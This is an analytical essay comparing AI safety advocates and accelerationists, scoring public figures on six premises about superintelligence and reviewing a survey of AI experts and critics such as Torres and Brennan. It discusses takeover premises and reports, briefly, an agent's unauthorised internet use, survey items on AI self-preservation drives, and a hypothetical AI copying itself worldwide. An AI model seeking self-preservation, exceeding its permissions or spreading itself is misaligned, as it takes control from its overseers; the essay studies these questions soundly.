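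Kapoor and Narayanan developed the idea with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts attitudes to AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that could slow its effects.

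- People who take only AI's power seriously expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks aside. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives here, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down.
- People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them.
- Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and think too few people do.

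In medicine, an enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease within a few years, and a defender of existing institutions might reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply but ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could make trials faster. They therefore favour removing some obstacles to the use of AI, as an accelerationist would, without assuming that the companies should build more powerful models as fast as possible.

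Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They worry that most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI could not yet do a researcher's whole job, but it could still contribute a lot to research, because an assistant can speed up a good scientist's work without being able to write a good paper alone. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

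### Ten positions on six premises

Yudkowsky and Amodei represent the safety side for comparison. Yudkowsky accepts nearly all the premises, but he is less definite about the second than his reputation suggests. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he demanded a worldwide shutdown of large training runs without giving a date for superintelligence. He thought it might arrive without warning, which is different from forecasting that it is near.

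Amodei is more moderate. Kapoor and colleagues link to his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the belief that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. He wrote there that AI smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. But he argued that it would not transform the world within days, because experiments and construction take time. He also signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in September 2026 he proposed a slowdown.

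In the table, "partly" covers qualified views and statements that pull in different directions. "Unclear" means that the person's statements don't settle the question.

| Person | 1. Reachable | 2. Near on current methods | 3. Explosion likely | 4. Own goals, hard to control | 5. Decisive power | 6. Extinction or cosmic future | Dated sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Accepts | Partly | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | TIME essay, 2023; geohot, 2026 |
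| Amodei | Accepts | Accepts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Extinction statement, 2023; essays, 2024 and 2026 |
| Verdon | Accepts | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Accepts | Truthdig, 2023; Reason, 2024 |
| Andreessen | Accepts | Partly | Partly | Rejects | Partly | Partly | Andreessen, 2023; a16z and Hale, 2026 |
| LeCun | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Scientific American and the debate about it, 2019; Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024; French Tech Journal, Brown University and Forlini, 2026 |
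| Sacks | Unclear | Unclear | Rejects | Unclear | Rejects | Unclear | Axios, 2025; CBS News, 2026 |
| Hotz | Partly | Unclear | Rejects | Partly | Rejects | Partly | geohot, 2026 |
| Trump | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Rejects | Scribner, 2026 |
| Jordan | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Unclear | Rejects | Cerf, 2026 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rejects | Rejects | Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025; Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 |

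Nobody in the table clearly rejects all six premises. LeCun and Jordan come closest, with five each. Jordan is the only one who rejects the first, that superintelligence is coherent and reachable. LeCun accepts it, since he expects machines to one day surpass people in every area.

Hotz rejects a fast takeoff, but in the same post he writes that machines, "or some hybrid", will probably succeed humanity as a species in the long term. He thinks they are much better suited to space than people are. This is closer to Verdon's vision than to LeCun's. However, Hotz's prediction doesn't commit him to superintelligence, since machines could succeed humanity slowly and peacefully, or simply by surviving better in space.

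He wants people to run AI on their own computers and have it obey every request, and he compares such an AI to his gun. As a test, he asked ChatGPT to help him get away with murdering his wife, and he counted its refusal as a failure of alignment. He now worries that AI will obey a company or government instead of its owner. But a species that succeeds humanity would presumably not take orders from it, so this view of AI as an obedient tool can't describe everything he expects.

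Trump's row is nearly empty because he denied the conclusion without saying what was wrong with the argument. His statement that "the robots will not be taking over" could mean that AI wouldn't attempt a takeover, which contradicts the fourth premise, or that an attempt would fail, which contradicts the fifth. His comparison of AI to oil suggests that he sees AI as a tool, but he may have meant only that AI will be valuable.

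Sacks is specific about competition but says much less about whether a very advanced system would have its own goals. This does not mean that he rejects the idea.

The marks also can't show whether a person welcomes what they expect, as Verdon does and Yudkowsky doesn't.

### Measuring the overlap

A simple way to compare two people is to divide the number of premises that both accept by the number that at least one of them accepts:

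overlap = premises both accept / premises either accepts

Someone who accepts all six premises has an overlap of 5/6, or 83%, with a person who accepts five, and 1/6, or 17%, with a person who accepts only one. If a critic compared that believer with nine people who accept five premises and one who accepts only one, the average overlap would be 77%. With one person who accepts five and nine who accept only one, the average would be 23%, even though nobody's views had changed.

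The measure can also allow for partial agreement. Each person scores 1 for accepting a premise, 0 for rejecting it and something in between for "partly". The overlap between two people is the sum of the lower score on each premise divided by the sum of the higher score on each. If "partly" scores 0.5 and "unclear" scores 0, Verdon and Yudkowsky overlap by 3.5/5.5, or 64%.

The next table gives the average overlap with Yudkowsky for three groups of accelerationists, using the marks above.

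| People compared with Yudkowsky | "Partly" counts as 0 | "Partly" counts as 0.5 | "Partly" counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon and Andreessen | 30% | 59% | 83% |
| LeCun, Sacks, Hotz and Trump | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| All six | 13% | 27% | 39% |

The average therefore ranges from 5% to 83%, depending on who is in the sample and how generously the scorer treats qualified answers. The choice of people matters more, because under every scoring rule Verdon and Andreessen overlap with Yudkowsky at least five times as much as the other four do.

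The figures for Sacks and Trump are low partly because neither has stated a view on some of the premises. If Sacks privately accepted all four premises on which his view is unclear, his overlap with Yudkowsky would rise from 0 to 58%, counting "partly" as half a point. Leaving out Sacks and Trump would leave only LeCun and Hotz in the group and raise its average to 23% with the same scoring, still far below the figure for Verdon and Andreessen.

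The measure has two other flaws. It doesn't count shared rejections, so LeCun and Jordan have an overlap of zero even though they reject four of the same premises. It also gives every premise equal weight. If "partly" counts as full acceptance, Andreessen agrees with Yudkowsky on five premises out of six. They disagree only about whether AI would have its own goals and be hard to control, but rejecting that premise is enough for Andreessen to dismiss the whole danger.

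### Field's survey of AI experts

The views of eleven well-known people can't show what AI researchers in general believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the roughly 1,090 Field emailed. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 66% of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

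Field drew up nine statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, read a short passage he assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The table gives some of the answers from before the reading, with group averages.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
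|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

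Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which is close to what others call superintelligence. The 27% who thought existing methods could produce it answered before the advances of 2026, so the figure may be out of date.

He found that respondents who thought AI would remain a tool were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch a system off. He called this combination the "controllable tool" perspective. Those with the opposite "uncontrollable agent" perspective expected AI to have self-preservation drives and worried about catastrophe. Respondents who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. On whether people can always turn AI off, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted anyone to build it. In this sample, the people who were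 keener on AGI tended to hold views closer to LeCun's than to Verdon's.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Of those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

This explanation is plausible for some people, but the evidence is thin. The 21% is about 23 respondents, and 29% of those is about seven. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's research, and even ten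 such people can strengthen a correlation in a group this small.

The reading experiment doesn't support his explanation much either. The texts were a passage by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, but unfamiliarity can't explain everyone's doubts. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019 and was not persuaded.

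The survey also barely covers several of the six premises. Field asked about current methods and control, but not about an intelligence explosion or whether superior intelligence gives decisive power, the points Sacks and Hotz dispute.

*The Economics of p(doom)* overstates Field's findings by describing them as two polarised camps. He grouped statements that tended to go together and did not sort people into camps. In his sample, 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe and 37% expected AI to remain a tool. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% held both views, perhaps because a tool without goals can still do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands.

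## What the disagreement does to the shared-worldview claim

Some accelerationists resemble AI safety advocates more than others do, so critics who say the two groups share a worldview need to word the claim more exactly before anyone can test it. The claim can mean at least five things.

| Version | Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All accelerationists hold the same premises about superintelligence as AI safety advocates. | One clear accelerationist who rejects them |
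| Core group | Effective accelerationists and some founders of AI laboratories hold those premises. | Signs that these particular people don't |
| Ancestry | The two camps got their ideas from the same earlier thinkers. | Separate origins for each camp's main ideas |
| Interests | The two camps benefit the same people, whatever they believe. | A dispute in which one camp's success costs those people money or power |
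| Effect | The two camps' rhetoric influences the public in the same way. | Audiences that react differently to each |

The examples of LeCun and the tech right refute the claim that everyone shares a worldview, but not the claim that a core group does. They affect the other three claims only when combined with evidence about history, money or audiences.

### All accelerationists

LeCun is a clear counterexample to the shared-worldview claim, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everyone. He opposes rules that would slow AI research but rejects five of the six premises. Sacks and Hotz also want fewer restraints, and both deny that an intelligence explosion is likely. Hotz is a less clear counterexample than LeCun because he expects machines to succeed humanity eventually. Trump and Vance are weaker counterexamples because neither has said what he thinks about most of the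 premises.

The shared-worldview claim becomes true by definition if only people who accept Verdon's philosophy count as accelerationists, and it then no longer covers most of the people who want AI to move faster. A defender of the claim would face this problem if they excluded LeCun because he doesn't call himself an accelerationist.

Another possible reply is that LeCun differs from the others only in his choice of words. In his Paris talk, which Language Log transcribed, he said that his team at Meta disliked the term AGI and called its goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He meant systems that learn how the world works, remember and plan, which sounds a lot like AGI. But he doesn't expect such systems to set off an intelligence explosion, develop goals their owners don't share or overpower anyone. He and Yudkowsky agree on little about machines except that they will one day be cleverer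 than people. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* describes him as perhaps the most prominent critic of the "LessWrong view" of AI safety.

The claim also fails on the safety side. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres wants tighter limits on AI than many safety advocates do, but rejects the posthuman future that supposedly unites the two camps.

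### Where Torres draws the boundary

Among Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks, only Andreessen is clearly a target of Torres and Gebru's criticism. In the Truthdig essay on e/acc, Torres calls him a leading accelerationist and treats his scorn for "existential risk" as superficial. Andreessen fears that "decels", people who want to slow technology down, will prevent the future he hopes for. Torres concludes that he worries about existential risk as much as longtermists do and only disagrees about where it comes from. That is fair if Andreessen thinks a slowdown could permanently ruin humanity's future, but if he thinks it would cause deaths and economic losses for some years, he has an ordinary policy objection.

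Torres does not mention LeCun or Sacks in that essay, but readers can apply Torres's later, stricter test, which is whether a person wants posthumans to exist. Verdon easily passes, while LeCun fails because he expects people to remain in charge of their machines. Sacks's arguments are about competition and regulation, so his view of posthumans is unclear. Andreessen's hopes are as grand as Verdon's but concern human beings, so the stricter test may exclude him even though Torres had already included him.

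Torres loosened the definition again in 2026. On September 15, Torres wrote on X that "TESCREAL" is "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview", and repeated the post a week later in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). By October 5, Torres was calling it "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", in a post included in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026).

The two added adjectives make a difference. If Silicon Valley has a single worldview, someone like LeCun, who spent about 12 years as a senior AI researcher at one of its largest companies, is hard to explain. He could be a dissenter from an orthodoxy, but then the claim is about how common the orthodoxy is, or how much power its believers have, and a list of famous believers can't establish either. Researchers could find out by interviewing a random sample of senior staff at the main AI companies.

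### Whether a quarrel can count as evidence

The problem with Torres's description of the dispute as a family quarrel is that almost any behaviour seems to fit it. When Verdon says that e/acc and effective altruism agree on quite a few things, Torres treats this as a sign of kinship. But the two groups have also been openly hostile. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Verdon's Beff Jezos account accused effective altruists of a plan to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt" (Fortune, 2023). Torres accounts for this hostility by saying that family disputes can be vicious.

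Probability theory doesn't allow both observations to support the same claim. Let H be the claim that two groups share a worldview, and let E be the observation that they get on well. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief in H and thinks the two groups are equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If learning that they are friendly would raise that belief to 70%, learning that they are hostile must lower it to 30%. If learning that they are hostile would leave the belief at 50%, learning that they are friendly must too, so whether the groups like each other is irrelevant to H.

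Torres has better evidence than that, however. The Truthdig essay compares what Verdon and the longtermists say they want. If Verdon had written that biological humans must always remain in charge, he would have contradicted Torres, as LeCun does. The claim about Verdon can therefore be proved wrong, as long as critics say in advance which beliefs a member must hold.

Torres partly does this in the October article, which criticises the term "AI successionism". A Vox writer defines successionists as people who think we should hand the world over to AI even if humanity goes extinct. Torres says that most people in the movement instead want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. These hopes are quite different, but Torres groups them because both involve posthumans taking over from our species. The grouping is legitimate, and it leaves out anyone who shares neither hope.

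The grouping goes wrong when a critic assumes the shared belief instead of checking for it. Torres argued in 2023 that the acronym needed neither a "D" for "doomer" nor an extra term for e/acc, because both were already variants of the movement. This is reasonable for Yudkowsky, who has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", but it doesn't follow for everyone who fears AI or wants more of it.

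### Brennan's objection

The title of Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the idea a "bungle", but the essay is more sympathetic to the label. Brennan compares Silicon Valley to American politics. Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law. Someone explaining America to the peasant would need the term "liberal democracy", and Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can help confused outsiders in the same way.

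The comparison also shows how little anyone can learn from such a label. A peasant who had learned about liberal democracy still couldn't guess how either party would vote on a tax bill. Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes the assumptions behind a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of the seven ideologies, and Globaia adds a similar caution to its digest of Gebru and Torres's paper.

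Torres can answer that the differences acknowledged in the e/acc essay are real but small compared with the similarities. The imaginary map illustrates this by placing effective altruism and accelerationism an inch apart. But distances on a map of ideas depend on what the mapmaker measures. The table scores three people on two questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Person | Wants a posthuman future in space | Wants AI slowed down |
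|---|---|---|
| Verdon | 1 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 |
| LeCun | 0 | 0 |

If both questions count equally, Verdon is as far from Yudkowsky as he is from LeCun. If the vision of the future counts three times as much as policy, Verdon is three times as far from LeCun as from Yudkowsky. If policy counts more, he is closer to LeCun. A historian of ideas has good reason to give the vision more weight, as Torres does, but a legislator who wants to know who will oppose a licensing bill should give policy more weight.

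Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". If this is right, LeCun and Yudkowsky could also hold identical values and still want opposite laws, because LeCun thinks engineers will be able to control advanced AI and Yudkowsky thinks they won't.

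Torres could fairly reply that philosophy affects how much risk people will accept. Someone who hopes for trillions of happy digital people has a reason to build superintelligence eventually, while someone without that hope might prefer never to build it. But this reply doesn't apply to LeCun, who wants advanced AI for more ordinary reasons, such as giving people assistants that help with their work.

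Brennan ends the essay by criticising Torres for having called for a halt to technological innovation and economic growth, and says that disabled people and premature babies would die without technology. That may be a good reason to reject Torres's politics, but it is less relevant here, because Torres could be wrong about economic growth and still be right about what Verdon and Yudkowsky have in common.

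### A core group of believers

LeCun's doubts are not evidence that other people reject the shared worldview. There is good evidence linking e/acc to it. Verdon named his company Extropic, borrowing a word the Extropians had popularised, and he has spoken favourably of a "transhumanist path forward".

There is also some evidence about the founders of AI laboratories. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so Musk seemed to be giving humanity a temporary role. Torres recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that the AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean Musk was ready to replace people with machines. A one-line post is weak evidence of Musk's philosophy, and he didn't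 say in it whether people would survive. But the post fits his earlier statements about spreading consciousness, and his beliefs matter more than most people's because he founded xAI.

The case for including Dario Amodei relies more on his past. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres calls him a "TESCREAList" based on a New York Times profile, which describes his enthusiasm to a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's book on the Singularity and his involvement in effective altruism and Rationalism. This shows what influenced Amodei, but people don't always keep the beliefs that influenced them. Torres read the same book in about 2006, was convinced by it and worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel, but later rejected the whole outlook. Amodei's recent essays are better evidence of his present views, and they suggest he partly accepts the premises.

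Torres was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and a friend of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026). This makes Torres a valuable witness to what the movement's leading figures believed in those years, but a less useful one to the beliefs of the thousands of people who have joined the AI industry since.

Even if a core group shares the worldview, it may not explain much about why companies are racing to build AGI, which is what Gebru and Torres want to explain. LeCun pursued human-level AI at Meta without expecting an intelligence explosion or a cosmic future, so people can want the technology without holding the worldview. Ordinary commercial motives can be enough. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that opposes the concentration of power in the AI industry, notes that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI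 as AI capable of generating $100 billion in profits, a goal someone could work towards without thinking about posthumans.

E/acc's popularity raises a similar doubt. According to The New Atlantis, the movement's arguments with AI safety and effective altruism don't explain why it suddenly appealed to a wider group of technologists. Some people who put "e/acc" after their names may have liked its optimism and paid little attention to its ideas about thermodynamics.

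Still, founders have an influence out of proportion to their number. LeCun shows that a large laboratory can operate without the worldview, but the race might not have begun when it did without DeepMind, OpenAI and the believers who backed them.

### Shared ancestry

The claim of a shared history is well supported for e/acc and much of AI safety. In a late 2023 interview for Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres described the seven ideologies as "a single tradition" going back about 30 years. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel exchanged ideas on the Extropians' email list in its early days. Yudkowsky later founded the annual Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and Bostrom and Goertzel spoke there.

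Torres uses this history to argue in *AI Safety, Explained* that the field has always aimed at more than safety:

1. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a cosmic, posthuman utopia.
2. Solving the "alignment problem" means making sure that superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the utopia.

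The conclusion follows if everyone still uses Bostrom's definition, and Torres limits it to the field "as traditionally conceived". Many people now mean something much narrower by alignment, such as an agent staying within its instructions, and they can want that without holding a theory of the cosmos. OpenAI, for instance, classed its agent's unauthorised use of the internet in September 2026 as misalignment.

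Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. They need more than an intellectual lineage to show this, because words and institutions often outlive the beliefs of the people who created them. The history suggests where to look for these prejudices, but only evidence about present attitudes and systems can show that they persist.

LeCun's disagreement with Yudkowsky can't refute a claim about intellectual ancestry, because opponents often share the same influences. His case against AI takeover does seem to have separate roots, since it draws on evolutionary biology and his experience designing neural networks. To test the claim for the tech right, a historian would have to find out where Sacks and Vance got their ideas. The reasons Vance gave in Paris were about industry, workers and national power, and those concerns are much older than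 transhumanism.

### Whose interests each camp serves

Some critics think what the two camps believe matters less than who benefits. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that technology executives' warnings about rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) says that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres similarly suggested in the 2023 interview that Musk already wanted to settle space and merge people with AI, then found a moral argument for doing so in longtermism.

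If Torres is right that Musk adopted the ideology to justify what he was going to do anyway, then it didn't drive him to do it, which also weakens the claim that ideas started the AGI race. Critics may be right that ideas drove some people to join the race and gave others an excuse for joining, but the same evidence can't support both claims about the same person.

The claim about interests could be true even if LeCun is sincere, because people can serve an industry without meaning to. Events could refute it, though, and a rough test came in September 2026, when technology shares slumped after Amodei proposed a slowdown. Shareholders clearly didn't gain equally from the two camps. Anthropic might have gained if a slowdown had preserved its lead, and Torres argues in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the company's stock market listing would send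 billions of dollars to effective altruism. But in that case, warnings and reassurance would benefit different rich people.

A critic could widen the claim and say that both camps serve wealthy technologists in general. Then a strict law, a weak law and no law could all count as confirmation, whoever lost money. To make the claim testable, the critic has to name a group and predict that it will do better whichever camp succeeds.

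### The sincerity argument

Critics can also point to financial interests to question whether the counterexamples are sincere. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sells chips, Sacks and Andreessen are investors, and LeCun runs a company that needs funding, so perhaps they deny the danger because admitting it would cost them money. Mother Jones mentioned the investments of Andreessen's firm when it described e/acc. If these people privately believed in superintelligence and takeover, the claim about all accelerationists might still be true.

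A financial motive is a good reason to give a person's word less weight. Suppose a chip seller would call AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Then

odds of safety after the statement = odds before × 0.95/0.90

Someone who began with a 50% belief that AI is safe should move only to about 51%. The statement is very weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. Even a seller who would say "safe" whether or not it was true would leave the listener at exactly 50%.

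The motive also doesn't predict everything these men say. An AI investor gains most if the public believes that AI is extremely powerful and perfectly safe. Andreessen's position fits this well, since he says that AGI has arrived and that it has no aims of its own. LeCun's fits less well, because in 2024 he was telling interviewers that language models couldn't reach human-level intelligence while he worked for Meta, which was developing them. That view suits his new company, but he held it before the company existed, and he then left a senior job to act on it. His argument about evolution and dominance dates from 2019.

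People on the other side face the same accusation. Jordan has dismissed AI companies' calls for a slowdown as theatre, and Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring the public to shape regulation. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, finds it suspicious that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are building the systems they warn about, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* Torres, who depends on newsletter subscriptions and is seeking funding for an anti-TESCREAL institute, also has a stake in the argument.

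Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence that the warnings are sincere. He had spent three years helping to train large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes the note, though the essay is otherwise very critical of the Rationalists. But sincerity doesn't show that the warnings are correct, since LeCun and Coxon can both be sincere and still disagree.

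### The effect on the public

The writer Molly White argued in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both assume a very powerful AGI is coming soon. She wrote that people who expect AI to soon kill everyone or cure every disease are easy to distract from current issues like badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights.

The AI Now Institute describes how warnings of extinction can have the same effect as advertising. They make flawed systems seem all-powerful, which attracts investment and customers. They encourage the idea of an arms race in which America must keep dangerous tools from China. They also reduce public debate to a choice between going faster and going slower, with little room for other questions about how people should use AI.

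The Trump administration's AI Action Plan complicates this argument because it presents AI as a race for global dominance without discussing superintelligence. The AI Now Institute itself gives an older example. In the 1980s, before the term AGI existed, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its failed Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. Politicians can evidently start an AI arms race without holding this worldview, so the fact that two groups both encourage such a race is poor evidence that they share the same beliefs.

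LeCun probably dampens the enthusiasm that White and the AI Now Institute dislike when he calls language models a dead end, and makes strict regulation seem less necessary when he says that AI poses no danger of extinction. Researchers could measure such effects by randomly assigning readers a warning of extinction, a promise of utopia, an interview with LeCun or an unrelated article, then asking them about present harms, investment and regulation. If White is right, the warning and the promise would both reduce concern about present harms. But they could still push opinions about regulation in opposite directions, so critics need to say which effect they mean.

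### A common enemy in September 2026

In September 2026, effective altruism came under attack from two directions. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on September 16, an X account linked to the Defense Department posted a picture of Trump with the message that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Two days later, Torres published the article on why readers didn't hate effective altruism enough.

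The administration and its allies criticised effective altruism for very different reasons than Torres did. They accused its followers of putting foreigners before citizens and of handicapping America in the AI race. Torres blamed the movement for producing Sam Bankman-Fried, for teaching people that they could work for "immoral" companies if they gave the money away, and for preaching modesty while one of its organisations spent $18.5 million on an Oxfordshire mansion. Torres's deeper objection is that its leaders want posthumans to replace our species.

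They also wanted opposite policies. Trump called AI takeover a hoax and wanted to win the AI race, whereas Torres wants to stop the race. In *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (2026), Torres treated a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks as potentially catastrophic and complained in the same newsletter that effective altruism was taking over the world. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Torres hoped the planned institute could influence new progressive members of Congress.

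Torres and the Defense Department agree on one factual point, that effective altruism has great influence over AI safety and over Anthropic in particular. This doesn't show that they share a worldview, because the claim is partly true and two groups with nothing else in common could agree on it.

The same standard has to apply to safety advocates and accelerationists. We can't infer the deeper beliefs of Verdon, Sacks and LeCun from their opposition to people who want to slow AI down, any more than we can infer Torres's from the attacks on effective altruism. Hostility is equally uninformative, since Verdon despises "doomers" but shares many of Yudkowsky's hopes.

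### Treating all sceptics as one camp

It would be just as wrong to treat everyone who holds the tool view, or who doubts that superintelligence is coming, as a single group. If a person can either accept or reject each of the six premises, there are 2^6 = 64 possible combinations, 63 of which include at least one rejection. In practice some combinations are much more common than others, but people who share only a rejection can still have very little in common.

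The AI Now Institute shows that doubting AGI doesn't make someone an accelerationist. Like LeCun, it doubts that current methods lead to AGI, and it cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling them up was unlikely to succeed. That survey came before the advances of 2026. LeCun responded to his doubts by raising money to build a different kind of AI, while the institute wants to curb the industry's power.

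Academic critics also differ. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares each step of the argument for an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment with events since 2023. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so one can reject predictions of catastrophe without opposing work to make AI safer.

Grouping the sceptics together probably misrepresents what people believe more than grouping Verdon with Yudkowsky, since those two at least share a positive vision of the future. It also distorts how strong the sceptics' arguments look. Trump's supporters could use LeCun's scientific reputation to support a claim that Trump never defended, and safety advocates could dismiss LeCun by pointing to Trump. If an AI system copied itself around the world in an afternoon, it would damage Hotz's argument that the physical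 world slows everything down, but LeCun's guardrails could still work on machines that had them.
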